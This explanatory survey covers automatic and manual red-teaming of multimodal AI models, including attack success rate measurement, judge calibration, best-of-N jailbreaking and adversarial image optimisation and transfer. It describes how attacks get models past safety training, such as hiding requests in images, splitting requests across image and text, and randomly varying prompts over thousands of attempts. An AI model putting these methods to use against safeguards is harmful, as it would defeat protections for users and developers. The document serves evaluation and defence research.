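# Automatic adversarial evaluation of multimodal AI models as an alternative to manual red-teaming

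## How multimodal models are tested by attack

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or robot actions. Developers test these models partly by attacking them, which means trying to make them fail in order to find their weaknesses before someone else does. This is usually called red-teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations in the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Red-teaming is manual when people write the attacks and automatic when a program does.

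This section covers four kinds of multimodal model. A vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, takes images and text as input and produces text. An image generator, such as DALL-E 3, turns a written description into a picture. A voice model, such as GPT-4o in its speech mode, responds to speech with speech. A robot policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into arm movements.

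Each additional type of input gives an attacker another way in, and safeguards that work on one type may not work on another. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that a vision-language model tested by Microsoft's red team usually refused to produce illegal content when the request came as text, but often complied when the request was in the image. An attacker can also split a request between image and text so that neither reveals it alone. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) identifies such splitting as a source of new kinds of failure.

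Models that produce speech, images or actions can fail in ways that a text model cannot. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when outside testers tried GPT-4o's speech mode, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Anyone checking only the transcripts would have missed this. An image generator can produce a harmful picture from an innocent-looking description. A robot policy's failure is a physical event, such as a cup falling to the floor, and there may be no text to inspect.

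### A manual exercise from brief to report

In the manual red-teaming process at OpenAI that Ahmad and colleagues describe, staff first write down what they do not know about the model and who might use it to harm whom. Then they pick testers to match. They prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. They also decide which version of the model the testers get. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product ships.

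The testers receive instructions, an interface and usually a format for their findings, then probe the model by hand. For each finding, they record the input, the output, the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Staff then compare the findings with company policy and, where no policy applies, decide whether to write one.

Red-teaming exercises within that outline differ in almost every respect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 manual and automatic exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions ranging from one line to several hundred words.

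*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one of the largest published red-teaming exercises. The researchers asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversations with text-only models. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

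Afterwards the researchers had reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement was weak, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 with the ratings reduced to yes or no. This statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The human judgement that automatic tests try to approximate is therefore itself inconsistent, which is relevant to criticism of those tests.

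### The automatic loop

In an automatic test, the tester chooses a goal, meaning a specific failure to provoke, and a program searches for an attack that provokes it. The program generates an attack, sends it to the target (the model or system under test) and scores the response. It then uses the score to revise the attack and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its query budget, the number of times it may call the target.

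Methods differ in what the program revises. It may change the pixels of an image or the wording of a request. In some recent work on text models, it changes the whole strategy. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the attacking program between rounds, while a fixed test harness scores the results. On models that played no part in the search, its average success rate was 17 points higher than that of the strongest competing method.

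Suppose, for example, that a tester wants to know how easily an app that describes photographs to blind users confuses one fruit with another. The tester tries to make the app call a green apple a pear by changing the photograph so slightly that a sighted person would still see an apple. The tester can query the app at most fifty times.

The tester has only black-box access to the app, which means they can submit a picture and a question and read the answer, but cannot see inside the model. This makes the search difficult, because an answer such as "a green apple" doesn't show whether the program's last change made "pear" more likely. With white-box access to the model's weights and internal activations, the program could compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make "pear" more likely.

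So the program uses another vision-language model, one with public weights. It gives this model the same question and reads the probability of the answer "pear", say 2 per cent. It changes the pixels slightly and checks again, repeating this until the probability reaches 60 per cent. Then it sends the picture to the app, which returns "a green apple on a table". The program keeps adjusting the picture using the public model and sends new versions to the app. On the twelfth call the app returns "this looks like a pear", and a script that searches the answers for the word "pear" records a success.

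### Three places where a proxy enters

The tester in this story is concerned about blind users getting wrong descriptions. At three points, the program used a proxy for something it could not access directly.

The borrowed model that stood in for the app is a surrogate, a model that the tester can inspect and uses to develop attacks for a different target. An attack transfers when it also succeeds on a model, or through an input channel, other than the one it was developed for. Eleven of the pictures in the example worked on the surrogate but did not transfer to the app. If all fifty had failed on the app, the tester would have learned little, since the app might be robust or might just differ from the surrogate. Testers use surrogates because gradient methods typically require full (white-box) access to the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not provide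 it. A surrogate is unnecessary if the tester has white-box access to the target or uses a program that learns only from the target's replies.

The search used the probability of "pear" as a stand-in for the failure. This is called a proxy objective, a quantity that a program can compute and optimise in place of what the tester cares about. A program can sometimes raise this number without producing the failure. For example, enough small changes might make the apple really look like a pear. The probability would then be high, but the app would not have failed, because a sighted person would also see a pear.

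In the example, a word search counted the results instead of a person reading each answer. Whatever decides whether a response counts as a failure is called the judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another model. The word search is a crude judge. It would count "this is an apple, not a pear" as a success for the attacker and miss "a ripe Conference", which is a pear. Most published work relies on automatic judges of some kind. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming text models. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used a language model as judge and 14 searched for phrases of refusal. Thirteen used human annotators, often alongside one of the other methods.

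The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which the judge counts an attack as successful within a stated number of attempts. The definition has to include the number of attempts because one success in fifty calls is a different finding from success on the first call.

The three proxies can fail independently. A test may use a perfect judge but a useless surrogate, or have white-box access to the real target but optimise the wrong quantity.

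### From crowdworkers to HarmBench

Researchers developed both manual and automatic red-teaming on text-only language models in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier flag offensive answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7 per cent. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to maximise the classifier's score, the rate rose above 40 per cent, but the model kept repeating one successful line of questioning, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". The method still relied on human work, because the classifier was trained on conversations in which paid workers attacked chatbots. Later that year Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers. By an automatic score of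 harmfulness, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no trend with size. The researchers called manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale, and left a direct comparison with automatic methods to future work.

By 2024 there were many attack programs and no common way to compare them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and showed that one neglected setting, the length of the response being judged, could change a success rate by up to 30 per cent. Several papers had also judged success by the same metric their attack optimised, so errors in the metric could not be detected. HarmBench fixed the response length, the judge and a list of 510 harmful behaviours, then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. None of the attacks worked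 on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one of them. The multimodal part was small, with 110 of the behaviours, each pairing an image with a request, tested on four vision-language models. The success rates for that part, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Plain request | Request written into the image | Optimised patch in the image | Whole image optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
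| InstructBLIP | 23 | 2 | 36 | 65 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 69 | 15 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46 | 9 | 82 | 83 |
| GPT-4V | 16 | 20 | – | – |

GPT-4V has no figures in the last two columns because those attacks need gradients and OpenAI gives outsiders only black-box access, so testers would need a surrogate model. The results for plain requests matter as much as those for the attacks. LLaVA 1.5 complied with 69 per cent of plain requests, so optimising the image added only about five points, whereas on InstructBLIP it added more than forty. Writing the request into the picture, which worked well for Microsoft's team, reduced compliance in the three open models and increased it only slightly in GPT-4V. Perhaps the open models read text in images too poorly to follow it. Whatever the reason, testers cannot assume that another model's image channel will be equally weak.

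### What each side claims

Advocates of automated testing say it is repeatable, cheap per attempt and broad. These claims are plausible, but each may need qualification.

A program with fixed settings can run the same test again, which no group of people can do, but its results depend on how people word its instructions. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model, the search method and the judge fixed and varied only the instructions across 22,500 attacks on five text models. Success rates were higher with instructions that gave examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined the harm. An automatic test is therefore repeatable only if its instructions are published.

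Whether automation saves time or money depends on the method. Paying people to write half a million questions would be too expensive. But Mazeika and colleagues needed twenty minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce a single attack with GCG, a gradient method for text, while the crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues completed about three conversations in twenty minutes.

The sources disagree about how much manual red-teaming can cover. Mazeika and colleagues hold that it cannot explore the full range of situations a model may meet. *FERRET* (2026), which presents an automatic attack framework for text and images, credits manual work with covering "vast and emergent topics" and automatic work with scale. They may mean different kinds of breadth, since a program can produce an enormous number of attacks that are all essentially about one topic, such as being invisible.

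The argument for human testers is that they can think of new kinds of failure and judge context. An automatic loop needs a goal before it can start, and people can't set one for a failure they haven't thought of. A program searching for offensive replies would probably not have noticed GPT-4o imitating its users. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that in a new domain, human experts have to supply the first examples and principles before automatic tools have anything to build on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) draws on earlier studies of practice to argue that automation widens coverage but lacks the contextual and ethical understanding needed to recognise real-world harms.

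The variety of human attacks also needs checking. In the Anthropic exercise, about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks, and some workers filled in a template repeatedly, much as a simple program would. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code from the models, although the models' training data included Python code.

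## What an attack success rate measures

Reports of automatic tests usually summarize the results as one number, the attack success rate, which readers use to compare attacks or models. An attack that succeeds on 65 per cent of its goals looks better than one that succeeds on 40 per cent, and a model looks safer if attacks against it succeed on 10 per cent of goals rather than 30 per cent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when such conclusions follow. They argue that many published ones don't, because the two numbers measure different things or measure them badly. Their experiments, from January 2026, all use text-only language models, but most of the argument also applies to images and sound.

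They start with a clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the old one. These figures wouldn't show that the new drug is better if the first covered two years and the second covered three. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it would estimate each rate more precisely without making the two comparable.

A comparison of attack success rates has to meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the rates are meant to measure make sense to compare. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

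Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity an attack success rate measures using a threat model with three parts. The success criterion is the rule for which responses count as failures, as an ideal expert would apply it. The distribution of goals describes which failures an attacker would try to cause, and how often. The conditions cover everything else that affects the outcome, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the model's settings. A real test uses a judge in place of the ideal expert and a list of prompts in place of the full distribution, so the success rate it reports is an estimate.

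In the fruit example, the criterion is a description that a sighted person would call wrong, the judge is a search for the word "pear", and the limit of fifty calls is one of the conditions. A criterion can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

### One attempt against 392

The number of attempts is an easy place to lose conceptual coherence. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

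1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to about 0.98, so a prompt that works one time in a hundred is almost certain to work at least once in 392 attempts. Even a prompt that works one time in a thousand would have about a one-in-three chance of working at least once.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. They compared this method with GCG, the gradient method for text, which adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string step by step. They ran GCG for 500 steps but drew only one response, using the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Generation Exploitation scored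 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

The 0.89 is roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is how often a single response did. Comparing them therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective, though it may still be the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would give GCG a success if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

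They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. They drew 49 responses from each setting, using the same 100 prompts. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed around 0.2, except at the most random settings. The rate for the best of 49 attempts rose steadily as the responses became more random.

A small example explains this odd-looking result. If two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 0.2 whether each prompt is tried once or 49 times. If each of the ten prompts instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 0.2, but nearly every prompt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. More randomness made the real prompts more like the second set. It lowered the chances of many prompts that used to work and raised others slightly above zero. Over repeated attempts, those small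 increases add far more successes than the lowered chances remove. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate also rose more clearly with randomness, so repetition doesn't explain the whole effect there.

Because repetition alone can raise the success rate this much, an elaborate attack should be judged by whether it beats repeated tries of the unmodified prompt. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models and counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but its baseline was a single try of the unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of its 160 prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the model set to give highly random responses. The success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

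The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the gap between 0.83 and 0.6 is large, and it is hard to credit the attack's ingenuity if asking 50 times might produce the same result. The same researchers recommend that anyone who reports the best of K attempts also report the success rate from repeating the plain request K times.

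### How success grows with attempts

They also mention a stronger baseline, which changes the prompt at random before each attempt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had measured how often this succeeds. Their program made small random changes to a harmful request, sent it to the model and repeated this until a response counted as harmful or the budget ran out. The request came as text, as writing in an image or as an audio recording. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The final success rates for three of the models, in per cent, were as follows.

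| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

The GPT-4o audio figure is for its real-time speech version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't accept audio. These models are old, but the way the success rate grew with more attempts is still of interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the plain text requests on a single attempt. With the random changes, the figure was 41 per cent after 100 attempts and 78 per cent after 10,000. A tester could truthfully report any of these numbers as the attack success rate.

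Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of input. The left side is zero when every request succeeds. Under the law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same factor. With natural logarithms, the left side for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase. When the researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final rates, their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The error was 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio.

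The power law is puzzling at first, because for a single prompt with a fixed p, the chance that all K attempts fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data. Each prompt follows the exponential curve, but p differs enormously between prompts. A few with very small values still fail after thousands of attempts, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. Llama 3 8B had no such prompts, since every one succeeded within the budget, and the attack success rate against it grew faster than a power law.

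A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 to within about two percentage points on average. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution did not fit its data, because some prompts succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100. A hundred failed attempts are too few to distinguish a prompt with p = 0.001 from one with p = 0, and the difference affects forecasts for larger numbers of attempts.

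Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the prompt succeeded less often than a rival attack when each had one attempt, but more often when each had fifteen. Giving both attacks the same number of attempts makes the comparison coherent, but the result holds only for that number, so a curve of success rate against number of attempts is more informative than a single rate.

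### Harmful prompts that break no rule

Two tests can agree on the attempts and still lack measurement validity, for example because of the goals they list. *JailbreakRadar* uses 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Sent once and unmodified, the prompts succeeded between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94 per cent of the time in some categories. Rates this high suggest that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

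Chouldechova and colleagues found that the supposedly harmful requests about adult content included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully and one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these questions would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

They then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. They found that fully answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, fully answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, but didn't specify the candidate, issue or audience. A model that answers "yes, tell me more" has not written any campaign material. In the sample responses published with the prompts, Llama 3 refused the one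 request that was clearly a violation.

*JailbreakRadar* reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as surprising given OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their own figure of 0.83 has the same problem because it comes from the same 160 prompts, and some of those successes must be ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

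Harmless prompts also make differences between models look smaller. Suppose half of a test's prompts are harmless and every model answers them. If one model complies with 10 per cent of the other half and a second model with 30 per cent, their overall rates are 55 and 65 per cent, so a threefold difference looks minor.

A higher attack success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult prompts were milder, since most test designers don't try to match difficulty across categories. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were a fair sample of what users send.

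### When the judge is wrong

Validity can also fail at the judge. Let a be the true success rate, the share of responses that really are failures under the criterion. The judge flags some of these correctly, and that share is its true positive rate, TPR. It also flags some harmless responses by mistake, and that share is its false positive rate, FPR. For one attempt per goal, the expected success rate adds the two kinds of flag together:

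E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Suppose systems A and B each produce 100 responses, and 50 of each are real failures, so a = 0.5 for both. On A's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it flags 38 real failures and 8 harmless responses, which gives a success rate of 0.46. On B's responses, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it flags 45 real failures and 15 harmless responses, which gives a rate of 0.60. The judge classifies 80 of the 100 responses correctly for each system, so anyone who checked only its overall accuracy would find nothing wrong and conclude that A is safer.

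If the tester knows the two error rates, they can solve the equation for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the judge flags real failures at a higher rate than harmless responses.

The measured score can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. With the judge's error rates for B, a system that never fails would still score 0.30. The overestimate would be largest for the safest systems and would shrink to zero at a true rate of 0.75. Above that rate, the score would be too low because missed failures would outnumber false alarms.

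To find TPR and FPR, someone has to label a sample of responses by hand and compare the labels with the judge's. This calibration step brings human work back into an automatic test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculated how much labelling is needed. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and a raw score of 0.3, about 200 labelled responses narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to ten percentage points, if the judge has scored a very large number of responses. That is a small amount of labelling for a test with thousands of attempts.

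Reusing a judge's error rates from one model's labelled responses to correct another model's results can give wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies judges marking exam answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, one judge's gap between TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by that gap, so when it is small, a slight error in the calibration becomes a large error in the result. Sharing one calibration between these two models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The tester needs labels from each target to find out whether sharing is safe, so much of the labelling work remains.

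Different judges can give the same attack on a language model different success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64 and 36 per cent, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test using multi-turn conversations, two recent judges differed by about 30 per cent in the success rates they gave the same models.

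Chouldechova and colleagues also reinterpret the HarmBench finding that success rates fall as responses grow longer. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rate changed with length. If so, fixing the response length, as HarmBench did, makes the tests uniform but does not correct the judge's errors.

False positives matter much more when each goal is attempted many times. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. Nearly every goal would then be counted as achieved, even though no attack worked.

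*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the results of five kinds of attack on four open text models. People reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated 5,205 of them harmless. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Four other judges did little better than chance on the same responses. That result probably overstates how badly these judges do in ordinary use, because the sample left out the easy refusals that the first judge had passed as safe.

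Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response themselves to guard against false positives, so their published rates don't have this inflation. But the search stopped at the first flag, so when they later overruled that flag, the request counted as a failure even if further attempts would have succeeded. For a few models, this flattened the curve at large numbers of attempts.

### What carries over to images and sound

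Neither formula depends on the type of input, so an attempt can be a new version of a picture or recording as well as a new wording. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful if any of five responses complies. Under that rule, a request with a one-in-ten chance of compliance per response would succeed 41 per cent of the time, so the paper's results are not directly comparable with single-attempt rates.

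The threat model needs more detail when a request appears in an image. With text, a tester can usually assume that the model has read the request. A vision-language model may fail to read writing in an image, and a response about something else then looks like safe behaviour. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a conditional success rate, which excludes cases where the model misunderstood the input. Suppose a model misreads 40 of 100 requests and complies with 30 of the other 60. Its ordinary success rate is 30 per cent and its conditional rate is 50 per cent. The ordinary rate describes the risk today, while the conditional rate suggests what might happen once the model gets better at reading images. A conditional rate would have helped to explain why the open models in HarmBench complied less often with requests written into an image.

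An attack success rate also depends on the image that accompanies a request. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful goals with six styles of wording, five kinds of image and two ways of delivering the instruction, as text or as writing in the image, and ran all 16,320 combinations on 16 models. Wording affected success rates the most. Images relevant to the task also raised them, especially images suggesting authority, such as identity cards and authorisation documents. Writing the instruction into the image had no consistent effect. Two vision-language tests with the same list of requests may therefore have different goals or conditions if their images differ, and a tester checking the goals against a policy has to look at the image and the words together.

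Judges built for text only partly carry over to multimodal models. A text judge can score a vision-language model's answers, but it needs the same calibration. Hughes and colleagues judged GPT-4o's speech by its text output, which is reasonable for harmful instructions but not for failures in the voice itself. A judge of generated images has to assess the images, and its error rates must be measured on images.

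### Failures that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues don't want every red-teaming exercise to produce a number. Some serve as what they call an "existence proof", showing that a failure can happen and sometimes revealing a kind of failure nobody had thought of. One confirmed recording of GPT-4o imitating a user was enough to show that OpenAI had a problem to fix. That conclusion didn't depend on the choice of goals or the number of attempts, but it still depended on the success criterion, since someone had to decide that the imitation was a failure.

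An automatic search can supply the same kind of proof. If a program finds one harmful response in 10,000 attempts and a person confirms it, the response is real even if the program's judge was unreliable on the other 9,999. A search that finds nothing proves much less. If a prompt works one time in a thousand, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time.

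## Images optimised on one model and tried on others

A search can also fail to find an adversarial image because it ran on a different model from the one being tested. A tester who can't get gradients from a closed model such as GPT-4V can optimise an image on an open model and send it to the closed one, but this is a useful test only if such images transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between more than forty open models and found that the images hardly ever transferred.

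### Adjusting pixels to make a response likely

The tester starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse and pairs each with a response that it should not give. A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. With white-box access, the tester can compute this probability for any response, including one that the model would almost never produce.

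A program then searches for a single image that makes all the chosen responses likely. It does this by lowering a quantity called the loss, which here is the negative log-likelihood of the responses:

L(image) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(responseₙ | requestₙ, image)

The index n runs over the requests and m over the models under attack, often just one. Each term contains the probability that model m assigns to response n given request n and the image. Less likely responses add more to the loss. With natural logarithms, a response with a probability of 0.36 adds about 1.0, and one with 0.01 adds about 4.6.

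The image begins as random noise or an ordinary photograph. At each step, the program computes the gradient and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model doesn't change. The fruit example worked the same way, with one question and one chosen answer, "pear". Images suit this method because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas GCG has to swap whole tokens.

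The tester then tries the finished image with requests that the program did not use. Researchers call an image universal if it also works on those.

### What the likelihood leaves out

The loss depends only on the responses that the tester wrote down. An image might lead the model to give different but equally harmful instructions, which the loss would not count. *AdvPrefix* (2024), a paper on text models, describes the ideal objective as the total probability of every response that the judge would count as a success. Nobody can list all those responses, so testers use only a few.

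A low loss can also overstate the harm. In AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, every target response begins with "Sure" and then restates the request. A model can produce that line and follow it with nothing useful. A harmful response may also open differently, and *AdvPrefix* calls the usual objective of forcing a fixed opening "misspecified and overconstrained".

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of success from attacking vision-language models with optimised text. Some attacks drew responses in the style of those they were optimised to produce. Others drew very harmful responses that looked nothing like them, and ranking the attacks by loss would have underrated these. Some other programs use a different proxy, targeting the model's internal activations instead of written responses.

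### Forty models and almost no transfer

Most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues studied had three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector that translates those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. They built 18 new models by combining six language models with three vision encoders, which let them test whether an image transfers more easily between models that share a part.

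Only some of the language models had been through safety training. Most of the vision-language models came from a family called Prismatic, whose developers did no safety training after connecting the image encoder to the language model. Connecting them can also weaken the language model's earlier safety training. These models were less protected than commercial ones, so strong safeguards can't explain why images failed to transfer to them.

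The researchers used three sets of requests and responses. The first was AdvBench, and they adapted the second by hand from conversations, like those Ganguli and colleagues collected, in which people had tried to provoke models. Language models generated the third set, about 60,000 pairs on 51 harmful topics.

The researchers measured the loss on held-out pairs and also had judges rate the models' answers. They tried three automatic judges but dropped LlamaGuard 2 and the HarmBench classifier because both often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the answers. The remaining judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). The researchers rescaled these ratings to 0 to 100 per cent. This score isn't an attack success rate, because 50 per cent could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were moderately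 harmful.

In the first experiment, images were optimised against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image succeeded on the model it was optimised for in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. None of the images transferred to any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Changing the starting image or the set of requests made no difference.

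Next the researchers optimised each image on eight models at once. Earlier work on text attacks and image classifiers had suggested this helps, presumably because an attack that works on many models has to exploit something they have in common. They tried three such groups, called ensembles. Each image succeeded on all eight models in its ensemble, even with new requests, and failed on every model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

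In 2024 Niu and colleagues had reported images that did transfer between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that scoring explains most of the difference from their own results. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense. They also didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. In one of their published examples, LLaVA wrote a fake news article when shown the attack image. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image, it wrote nearly the same article.

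### Near relatives

The researchers had to use nearly identical models to find any transfer. They gave four models the same components and starting weights, then trained one on a basic dataset and the other three on that dataset plus extra material. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The score on the first model was about 87.5 per cent.

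Further training weakened the effect. The researchers optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. Versions with slightly more training were still fairly vulnerable. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40 per cent, close to the 30 per cent without an attack.

The image did not transfer at all to one closely related model, which began from the same weights as the attacked model and performed equally well. Its developers first trained the connector alone, then trained the connector and language model together. The attacked model's training omitted the first stage.

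The researchers then used nine closely related models, optimising images on one, two or eight of them and testing on one left out. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew, and with eight models the score was close to the maximum. The model trained in two stages was again the exception. So a large ensemble helps if its members are closely related to the target. The earlier ensembles of eight failed because their members were not closely related to it.

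Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes a measure for text models that compares which inputs each model represents as close to one another. But calculating it requires access to both models' internal representations, so testers can't use it to choose a surrogate if they lack that access to the target.

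### Why the images stay on one model

One explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues is that an image gives the program too much freedom. A string of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible values, while a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has about 10^1,900,000. With that many options, the program can probably find an image that exploits the quirks of whatever models it is attacking. That would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. The results for closely related models also fit this explanation if those models share most of their quirks.

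The failure on the model trained in two stages suggested a second explanation. Training the connector alone first means joint training starts from a different connector, so the researchers suspected that how image information enters the language model matters a great deal.

Gupta and colleagues developed this idea with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is the network's internal representation of it as a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. Now rotate the representation, and rotate the weights to match. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, although its internal numbers are different.

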